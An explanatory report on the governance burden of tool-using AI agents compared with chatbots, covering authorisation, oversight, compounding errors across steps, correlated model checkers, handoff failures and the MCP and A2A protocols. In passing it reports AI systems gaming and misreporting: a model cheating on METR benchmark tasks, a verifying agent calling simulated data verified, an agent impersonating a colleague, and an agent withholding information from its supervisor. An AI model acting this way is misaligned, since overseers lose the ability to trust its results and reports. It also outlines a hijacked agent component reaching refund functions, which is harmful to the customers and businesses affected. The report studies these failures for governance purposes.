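# The governance demands of AI agents that plan, use tools and act across systems, compared with chatbots

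## What changes when an AI system can plan, use tools and act in other systems?

A chatbot answers a person's message with text and takes no action in other systems. The person reads the answer and decides what to do. An AI agent plans, acts through other software, observes the result and repeats these steps until its own output marks the task as done. Both are usually built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. An agent passes part of the LLM's output to other software, which carries it out.

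Government security agencies make the same distinction. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes generative AI as making content for people to use or act on. Agentic AI connects such a model to software systems so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types and also treats the move to agents as a change from producing outputs to acting.

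A model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) complains that this wastes time because "you become its hands". But it is also a safeguard, because the person who has to open the record or send the email can notice that the advice does not fit the facts. Many people don't check, though. In a survey for the consultancy Avanade, covered in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 45% of respondents believed that their people use AI output without checking it.

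### The loop, and the software around the model

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and starts again. They use "plan" to mean only that the output looks like what a person would produce when planning. They also use the loop to decide what counts as an agent. A fixed workflow does not count, because a developer sets the sequence of steps in advance and a model may do a step but does not choose the next one.

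This matters for governance because reviewers can read a fixed workflow from end to end before it goes live, but they cannot do the same for an agent. An agent's sequence of steps does not exist until the agent runs, and it may differ between two customers with the same complaint.

A language model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. Reid and colleagues call this software the harness. It gives the model the task and a description of each tool. The model's reply may then contain a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as read a record or send a payment. A call for a refund might consist of the tool's name, an order number and an amount. The harness runs the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model produces either another call or a closing message. Additional software, called the scaffold, supplies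 the particular tools, memory and planning aids.

A company can also place an approval checkpoint in the harness, so that a payment doesn't go through until a person approves it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes an agent's action space, which is the set of actions its tools make possible, from its autonomy, which depends on configuration. The same coding agent can stop for permission before each command or run many commands from a single prompt. Stein also divides tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the model.

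### One refund, six systems

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that an item arrived damaged, and the shop's chatbot replies with the refund policy. The chatbot needs permission to read one document. The customer reads the reply before doing anything, and an employee later handles the refund.

An agent that receives the same message reads the ticket, checks the order, issues the refund, corrects the accounts, notifies the warehouse and emails the customer. The case is fictional, and a real agent might take the steps in a different order.

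| Step | System touched | Permission the agent needs | Where a person could look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Support desk | Read customer messages | When the ticket arrives, before the agent starts |
| Check the order | Order database | Read orders and customer details | Before the refund, by comparing order and complaint |
| Issue the refund | Payment provider | Send money, up to some limit | Before the payment goes out |
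| Correct the accounts | Accounting ledger | Post entries | Before posting, or at the next reconciliation |
| Notify the warehouse | Warehouse system | Create a return or change a stock record | When warehouse staff open the notice |
| Email the customer | Company mail account | Send messages in the shop's name | Before the message leaves |

Two of the six steps only read data. The other four change something, and some of those changes are much harder to undo than others. An accountant can reverse a ledger entry the same afternoon, but recovering a payment means asking the customer for it, and nobody can unsend the email. The last column shows where a person could check, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. If the shop sets no checkpoint, the first people to see anything may be the customer and a warehouse worker, whose notice doesn't include the payment.

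Cross-system execution means carrying out one task through several separately controlled systems, as in this example. The shop may own the order database, but the payment provider has its own rules and logs, and the finance team may run a ledger that the support team cannot open.

The task also needs orchestration, which means deciding which agent, tool or person does each step, in what order and with what information. A developer decides this beforehand in a fixed workflow, but in the refund case the model decides it during the run. The shop could instead split the job among a support agent, a refunds agent and an accounts agent. A handoff occurs each time one agent, workflow or system passes the task and its information to the next.

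### Four practices that make up the burden

The governance burden of an AI system is the work of authorising, testing, supervising, recording and answering for what it does. This work can be conveniently divided using the four practices that Reid and colleagues concentrate on in their Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, which are authorisation, evaluation, oversight and attribution. They chose these practices because they argue that agents put particular strain on them. The Australian AI Safety Institute released the research in August 2026, according to Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*. Reid and colleagues had systems of several agents in mind, but the same practices apply to a single agent and to a chatbot, though a chatbot requires less of this work.

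Authorisation means ensuring that each action falls within a mandate from a principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. The shop has to approve which documents the chatbot may use and which subjects it may discuss. For the agent, the shop has to specify, for each system, which records the agent may read or change, how much it may refund and to whom.

The shop also can't do this just once. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over that component. Because the agent relies on stored approvals, the attacker can reach account functions that should require a new check for every request, and can then move on to neighbouring agents that handle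 billing and refunds.

Evaluation means testing, before and during use, whether the system is fit for its purpose. The shop can test the chatbot by comparing its answers with the policy. This testing matters because chatbots can get rules wrong. New York City's MyCity chatbot, an example Rystrøm and colleagues use, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. To test the agent, the shop has to check the state of all six systems after whole runs, including runs in which the order lookup fails or the ticket is ambiguous, because a small early mistake can affect every later step.

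Oversight is people's ability to see, understand and stop what the system is doing. The customer reads each of the chatbot's answers before acting on it, and staff can sample conversations later. But somebody needs to be able to watch the agent as it runs and stop it before the money is sent. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore expect governments that use agents to need new capacity to monitor live systems and intervene in them, because judging results afterwards is too late.

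Attribution means establishing which agent, component or person caused an outcome, which is a separate question from who is legally responsible. A conversation log is usually enough for the chatbot. For the agent, the shop needs a trace, the linked record of its inputs, tool calls, handoffs and results, and has to match it against the records of six systems. Reid and colleagues consider attribution straightforward record-keeping for a single agent and difficult for chains of several agents. This seems to slightly understate the difficulty for a single agent when an outside payment provider holds some of the records.

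Some of this work is familiar, since a shop already limits what its refunds clerk may do and keeps an audit trail. Reid and colleagues argue that organisations can extend such practices to agents without reinventing them. The comparison is weaker when agents act faster than anyone can review, and when one flaw repeats in every running copy of the same agent.

### Protocols for tools and for other agents

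Developers gave language models tools before there was a common standard for doing so. Rystrøm and colleagues say agentic systems emerged in 2023, citing work from that year by Yao and colleagues on models that alternate between reasoning and action.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now the dominant standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). An MCP server is a small program that presents tools, such as a calendar or an order database, in a standard form that any compatible agent can call. Outside developers soon began building servers. Stein found an unofficial server for Google Calendar on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. AI increasingly helps to write the tools. Stein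 detected AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. MCP's largest revision, released on 28 July 2026, made several changes that affect governance. It tightened the rules for logging in to tools, including a mandatory check on which service issued an authorisation. It formally adopted a method for running long jobs, in which the server returns a reference and the agent collects the result later, even after a crash or restart. Companies can also manage access centrally. In Claude, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator authorises a connection once and staff inherit access through their existing groups. This avoids many repeated approvals, but it lets one decision cover whatever those staff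 and their agents later do through the connection.

Anthropic put monthly downloads of the MCP development kits at more than 400 million in July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, but use is clearly growing.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that connects agents to each other, as MCP connects them to tools. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Before A2A, agents from different suppliers could not pass work to each other without custom code for each pairing. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task, with no person arranging the handoff. A rival protocol from IBM merged into A2A in August 2025, version 1.0 added signed cards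 for verifying identity in March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An organisation can support the standard without using it, but some uses are in production. Huawei's phone assistant passes long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat lets a phone assistant start messages and calls, with authorisation required on both sides.

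Writing custom code for each connection was expensive, but in many companies it was probably also when someone had to ask whether the connection was a good idea. A standard protocol reduces the technical work, so a company that still wants someone to ask that question has to arrange for it separately.

### Where agents are at work in 2026

Stein examined 177,436 public MCP tools, estimated their use from downloads, and found that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Download counts don't show whether anyone ran a tool, and the study misses the private tools that companies build for themselves, which would most likely include a refund tool.

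Reid and colleagues found two dominant patterns of agent use in mid-2026. Inside organisations, agents help staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program can check the output. For customers, companies deploy tightly limited agents that extract information from documents or use a handbook to answer queries. Agents designed to coordinate were rare, except in coding products, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, though office agents sometimes interacted by accident through a shared document or calendar. In customer-facing systems with several agents, one typically passed the query and the whole context to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time.

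This picture comes from consultations rather than a survey, and the acknowledgements list only ten people consulted on industry practice. Surveys from the same months are broadly consistent with it. Between April and June 2026, Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations that were all at least piloting agents. Even in this group, only 15% had reached scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents, and 25% expected agents to coordinate across functions within two years. Still, 15% is higher than the consultations alone would suggest.

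In McKinsey's survey of May and June, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, against about two in ten for agents, ITPro reported. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The share scaling agents did not exceed 12% in any single business function, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

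Two surveys from the autumn seem at first to disagree about how much companies let AI act without human approval. TCS (2026), the Indian IT services company, reported in November that 9% of executives had agents that could securely coordinate workflows across enterprise applications, and that 10% of enterprises let agents carry out decisions without human approval across several functions. It surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, according to Gadgets Magazine's *Executives like AI's productivity boost* (2026). In Avanade's survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI can act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no approval.

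Much of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions. Avanade asked managers about their own teams and about five kinds of AI, from chatbots to older process automation, and counted any freedom to act within rules. Fewer managers reported autonomy by a stricter test. According to The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*, which dates the fieldwork to August and September, 19% said generative AI completes defined processes from end to end without routine approval. TCS asked about AI acting independently across business functions. Both companies sell AI services and so have an interest in the results, but their figures are compatible, since many firms let AI run unattended inside one bounded process and few let it work across different parts of the business.

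The refund agent, which works across support, payments, accounts and the warehouse, is therefore ahead of ordinary practice in late 2026. Most companies with customer-facing agents use them only for the tasks in the first two rows of the table, reading the message and looking something up.

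## Why do small errors matter more over many steps?

A chatbot's mistake stays in one message, but an agent uses the result of each step as the starting point for the next. If it looks up the wrong order at step two, it then refunds the wrong amount, posts that amount to the ledger and emails a confirmation, even if every step after the lookup works perfectly.

This means that an agent can be very reliable at each step and still fail quite often at whole tasks.

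### The basic calculation

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and the task succeeds only if every step does. The task then succeeds with probability p^n, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the six-step refund about 94% of the time, a 20-step task 82% of the time, a 50-step task 61% of the time, and a 69-step task about half the time.

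If a check after each step catches and repairs a share c of the errors, a step fails only when the agent makes an error and the check misses it. This has probability (1 − p)(1 − c), so the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). If p is 0.99 and c is 0.8, each step succeeds 99.8% of the time, and the agent completes fifty steps about 90% of the time.

| Steps in the task | No check | Check repairs half of errors | Check repairs 80% of errors |
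|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 82% |

A check that repairs 80% of errors makes a task about as risky as an unchecked task one-fifth as long. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a task with 100 checked steps and one with 20 unchecked steps both have about an 82% chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors.

Checks can also introduce errors, because a checker sometimes "corrects" work that was right. If the same check spoils one correct step in 200, success over fifty steps falls from 90% to about 71%. So anyone who adds a check needs to measure how often it introduces errors as well as how often it fixes them.

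### Where the calculation goes wrong

Errors at some steps don't matter much. If an agent searches for an order under a misspelt name and finds nothing, it can search again and lose only a few seconds. The formula counts that error as a failed task, so it overstates the chance of failure here.

Errors also cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of the shop's tickets are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but over fifty steps the agent completes 95% of the easy tickets and only 38% of the hard ones, or 67% overall. That is higher than the 61% from the formula, but the average doesn't show how badly the agent serves customers with hard tickets.

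Other evidence suggests that the formula can be too optimistic. According to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the risk of failure at each step rises as a run gets longer, and performance can collapse within as few as sixteen self-directed steps. *Staying on Task* (2026) points to one possible reason. Accuracy fell steadily with length for every model that could do its synthetic tasks at all. In a task that involved sorting identifiers, the models could still sort but lost their place, often producing properly sorted lists that answered the wrong problem.

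Agents can also repair their own mistakes, which the formula ignores unless c accounts for repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an LLM read 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems in full and record where the error began in each. The median starting point was 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

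An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the faulty information. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

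They also describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These runs are limited evidence because they all failed, so the sample leaves out runs in which agents recovered from their errors. No human has yet checked the LLM's labels against a sample of the runs, and almost none of the runs changed anything in a shared or outside system. Still, they are a reason not to assume that c is high just because the evidence needed to correct an error is available.

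The calculation is therefore a rough guide, and there is no accepted formula to replace it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

### A second model often makes the same mistake

The obvious way to raise c is to have another model check the work. This helps less when the two models' errors are related, which they usually are.

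*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

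Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore helps less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

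A checker misses more of an agent's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and that a checker answers each question afresh with 90% accuracy, choosing among one right and three wrong options. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the agent's, it will miss about 3% of the agent's errors by picking the same wrong answer. If instead it is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it will miss 30%. The chance of getting every step right in a fifty-step task would then fall from 98% to 86%, even if every disagreement led to a perfect repair.

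Having several models vote doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, where models can only be wrong in a few ways. Exact agreement would probably be less common in open-ended work, but a checker can still let an agent's mistake pass if it looks plausible, even if the checker wouldn't have made the same mistake.

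A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement avoids much of this problem. The shop's payment software can compare the refund with the price in the order database and block any refund above that price. This stops inflated refunds no matter how plausible the agent's explanation sounds, though it won't catch a refund on the wrong order.

### A bad first answer, followed by two reviewers

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tracked errors through a sequence of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and school-style exam material. The order was fixed and the models used no tools, so this was a fixed workflow under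 this report's definitions.

The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on the programming questions to 40% for GPT-4o on the exam questions. Barrak concludes that most failures that the later models didn't repair began with the planner, and that its error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. The executors and critics had repair rates of 1% to 10% and spoiled correct answers at rates of 0.25% to 1.9%.

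Those repair rates look very low, probably because they are shares of all questions rather than of the wrong answers. The two combinations in which GPT-4o planned ended with 77% and 91% of the exam questions right, so the later models must have fixed many of its errors.

How much the reviewers fixed depended on the task and on which models they were. On the logic questions, GPT-4o got 29% of its first answers wrong. After two more copies of GPT-4o reviewed the work, 29% of the final answers were still wrong. When Claude and Gemini reviewed it instead, the figure fell to 19%. This fits the evidence on shared errors, although three copies of GPT-4o improved on the first answers to the exam questions.

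Barrak's case against the planner also depends partly on the scoring rule, which counts any error present at all three stages as the planner's, even if the executor or critic would have made it alone. The experiment is good evidence that later reviewers often leave a bad first answer in place, but weaker evidence that the first answer caused the final one.

### More agents, arranged in different ways

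*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising agents in a larger experiment. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, using nine models and six task sets that included web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same overall computing budget.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Extra work from coordination errors |
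|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7 | 1.0× |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11 | 17.2× |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 26 | 7.8× |
| One agent that directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 28 | 4.4× |
| A director, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 44 | 5.1× |

The last column estimates how much extra computation the agents' coordination failures caused, so a figure of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The independent agents failed 63% of their tasks and the single agent failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the analysis controlled for other features of each arrangement, this estimate had no significant relationship with success.

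The differences between tasks were much bigger. On financial analysis, a team with a director scored 81% higher than a single agent, because its members could research filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent, and it used up its budget on messages. Teams also tended to help little or do harm on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

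The refund looks more like the planning task than the financial one, since most steps depend on the step before. A shop that splits it among three agents shouldn't expect fewer errors from the split alone, and each handoff could lose information. The shop would also have to test the three agents together, because good results from each agent separately wouldn't predict how the team performs.

### How long a task can agents finish in 2026?

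The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. METR times how long human experts take to do tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours.

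This progress has surprised people who follow it closely. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that already felt much too conservative to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

But completing a task half the time is a low standard for issuing refunds. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. Real risk isn't constant, so these figures are rough, but the usable task length shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

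METR is also running out of hard tasks for its tests. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. In June it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. By 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

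Results from ordinary work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own internal use. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Test tasks are usually self-contained and easy to mark, while work inside a company often isn't.

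### Testing an agent means running it many times

Suppose an agent succeeds at a given task 90% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is almost 100%, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Someone choosing a research assistant may care mostly about the first number, since they might need only one good result, while a shop that handles the same kind of refund every day needs the agent to succeed consistently.

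The 43% figure holds if the eight runs are independent and the 90% applies to each task. An agent could also score 90% by always succeeding at nine types of task and always failing at the tenth. That agent is much easier to govern, because the shop can send the tenth type to a person.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. They run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

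Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks covered general research and simulated airline customer service, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Consistency was low across all the models, even though the researchers reduced random variation wherever a model's settings allowed it. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Many were also sensitive to wording, so a request to "cancel my subscription" might succeed where "end my plan" fails.

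In the refund case, the shop's procedure requires the agent to check the customer's order before paying. An agent that pays first has broken the procedure, even if the payment turns out to be correct.

The number of possible paths also grows too quickly for testers to check them all. An agent with three plausible choices at each step can take 729 paths over six steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty. Testers therefore have to sample, and detecting rare failures takes large samples. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. For a limit of one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. The tester may have to start again if the model or a tool changes.

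The final result isn't enough to judge a run. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how often every repeated run succeeds, leaves the stored data correct and has no side effects elsewhere. In the airline tests, Rabanser and colleagues used an LLM to check the full record of each conversation for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The LLM may have missed some violations, as can any model that checks another.

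The tests can be faulty. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. In 25 of the 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced.

An organisation also cannot rely on tests of what the model says. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviewed 24 sources and found that safety in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls. A model that would refuse a request in conversation may still carry it out through a tool. A shop that has tested its chatbot would therefore have to test the agent's actions separately, even if both use the same model.

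### Won't better models solve this?

Better models will help a lot with tasks of fixed length. If success per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, the agent completes the six-step refund 99.4% of the time and a fifty-step task 95% of the time. A shop that uses the agent only for refunds could reasonably expect to spend less on corrections with each new model.

People tend to give better models longer tasks, though. If errors become ten times rarer and tasks become ten times longer, the failure rate barely changes. A task of 500 steps at 99.9% reliability per step succeeds about 61% of the time, the same as a task of 50 steps at 99%. The evidence that organisations do lengthen tasks is indirect, such as the shift towards action tools and MCP's new support for long jobs. Organisations probably won't all lengthen their tasks at the same pace as models improve, but few are likely to leave them unchanged.

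Reliability has also improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability across 24 months of new models, with moderate progress on customer service and hardly any on general research tasks. The most capable models broke the fewest rules, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve the same problem.

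The errors that remain may be harder for another model to catch, since more accurate models share more of their mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, similarly reports that large models in groups reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. One explanation it offers is that stronger models write more persuasive justifications, so other models are more likely to defer to them.

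How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. Even at 99.4% success, a shop that processes 10,000 refunds a month would get about 60 wrong, and it would still need a way to identify them.

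## What is lost when work passes from one agent to another?

When one agent passes a task to another, it usually sends a message about the task that leaves out some of what it had read. The second agent often has no way to look at the missing material, so a handoff can go wrong even when each agent does its own job well.

### One handoff, step by step

Suppose the shop splits the work of handling a refund among an intake agent, a refunds agent and an accounts agent. A customer reports that a lamp arrived broken. The intake agent reads the ticket, the order and the earlier correspondence, including a note from an employee who mailed a replacement on Tuesday.

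The intake agent then writes a summary for the refunds agent, reporting that the lamp arrived broken, that a photo confirms the damage, and that the order is 12 days old and cost $40. All of this is true, but the summary omits the replacement.

The refunds agent follows a rule that allows a refund if a photo confirms the damage and the order is less than 30 days old. The order described in the summary meets both conditions. The summary doesn't mention a replacement, so the customer receives a $40 refund as well as a new lamp.

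No system reports an error. Programs produce error messages when they detect a specific problem they check for, such as a missing order number or a refund above the purchase price. Here the summary was readable, the amount was within the limit, the payment provider accepted it and the ledger balanced. The customer has little reason to complain, so the shop might notice only if someone later compares refunds with shipments.

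The refunds agent could have asked whether anyone had already sent something. Reid and colleagues include this pattern in their list of communication failures, where the sender leaves out something important and the receiver fills the gap with an assumption instead of asking. But the receiver has to notice the gap before it can ask, which is difficult when a fluent summary looks complete.

Handoffs can fail in other ways too:

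| Failure | What the intake agent passes on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | The lamp is broken, with nothing about the replacement | The customer gets a refund as well as a new lamp |
| Misread fact | "Two lamps, $40, one broken" | The refunds agent takes $40 as the price of each lamp and refunds twice what it should |
| Changed goal | "Resolve the complaint", when the customer wanted only a new lampshade | The refunds agent pays back the price of the whole lamp |
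| Wrong recipient | The whole ticket, in which the customer mentions a recent operation | The notice to the warehouse includes the customer's medical details |

### What a form can and can't catch

One remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. A program can then check that every field is filled in before the next agent sees the handoff. Reid and colleagues consider this one of the most effective technical measures. They cite engineers at GitHub, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

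The shop's form might have fields for the order number, the item, the price, whether a photo confirms the damage, and whether anyone has sent a replacement. If the intake agent leaves "replacement sent" empty, the program won't pass the form on. The agent then has to check, finds the employee's note and enters "yes", so the refund doesn't go out.

Reid and colleagues give a similar example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate summary that doesn't mention a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request came as a form instead, the booking agent would stop at the empty fields for airport and cabin class and request the missing details.

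If the form sets "replacement sent" to "no" by default, a field that the agent forgot looks the same as one that it checked. A model that has to fill in every field may also enter "no" without checking, because that is the likely answer for most damaged items. A "not checked" option would help, as long as choosing it also stops the payment.

A form doesn't show whether an answer is correct. The intake agent might enter "no" because it searched the order database, when the employee recorded the replacement only in the warehouse system. The answer can also go out of date, for example if the employee posts the lamp five minutes after the agent fills in the form. And the form covers only problems that somebody anticipated. If the customer has also asked their bank to reverse the original payment, and the form has no field for that, the shop may pay twice.

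Where a mistake would be expensive, the shop can have its payment software check the shipping record directly just before it sends money. The refund then depends on that record rather than on what the intake agent wrote. Somebody has to build and maintain that connection, so most shops would probably do it for only a few fields.

### How many failures come from handoffs?

Much of the later research on this question starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected records of runs from seven multi-agent systems. Human experts read about 150 of the records without preset categories, noted what had gone wrong and grouped similar problems. They refined the definitions until separate readers assigned nearly the same labels, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An LLM then applied the labels to a larger collection,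 which had grown to 1,642 records by the latest version of the paper.

The study sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor system design or specification, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early version of the study attributed 37% of failures to misalignment between agents. In the latest version the share is about 32%, which is the source of the common claim that miscoordination causes one in three failures.

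Most of these failures aren't lost messages. The most common one in the group, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent acting inconsistently with its stated reasoning. This can also happen to an agent working alone. Without it, the group's share falls to about 19%. Drifting off the task accounts for 7.4% and failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%. Withholding information, the category closest to the omitted replacement, accounts for only 0.85%.

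In one example of withheld information, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address without telling the supervisor this.

The true share of omissions may be higher than 0.85%, because a reader of the record has to notice what is missing. An omission can also show up later under another label, such as poor checking. Still, the study gives little evidence that lost information is the main reason multi-agent systems fail. Its percentages are shares of failures rather than of tasks, and the models were older than those in use today.

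Later work has mostly kept these categories and added to them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched two of its three case studies to them. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which didn't fit any single category.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) extends Cemri's work the furthest. Cemri's systems each served one principal, whereas in this study every agent had its own principal and private documents and tools. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 kinds of failure.

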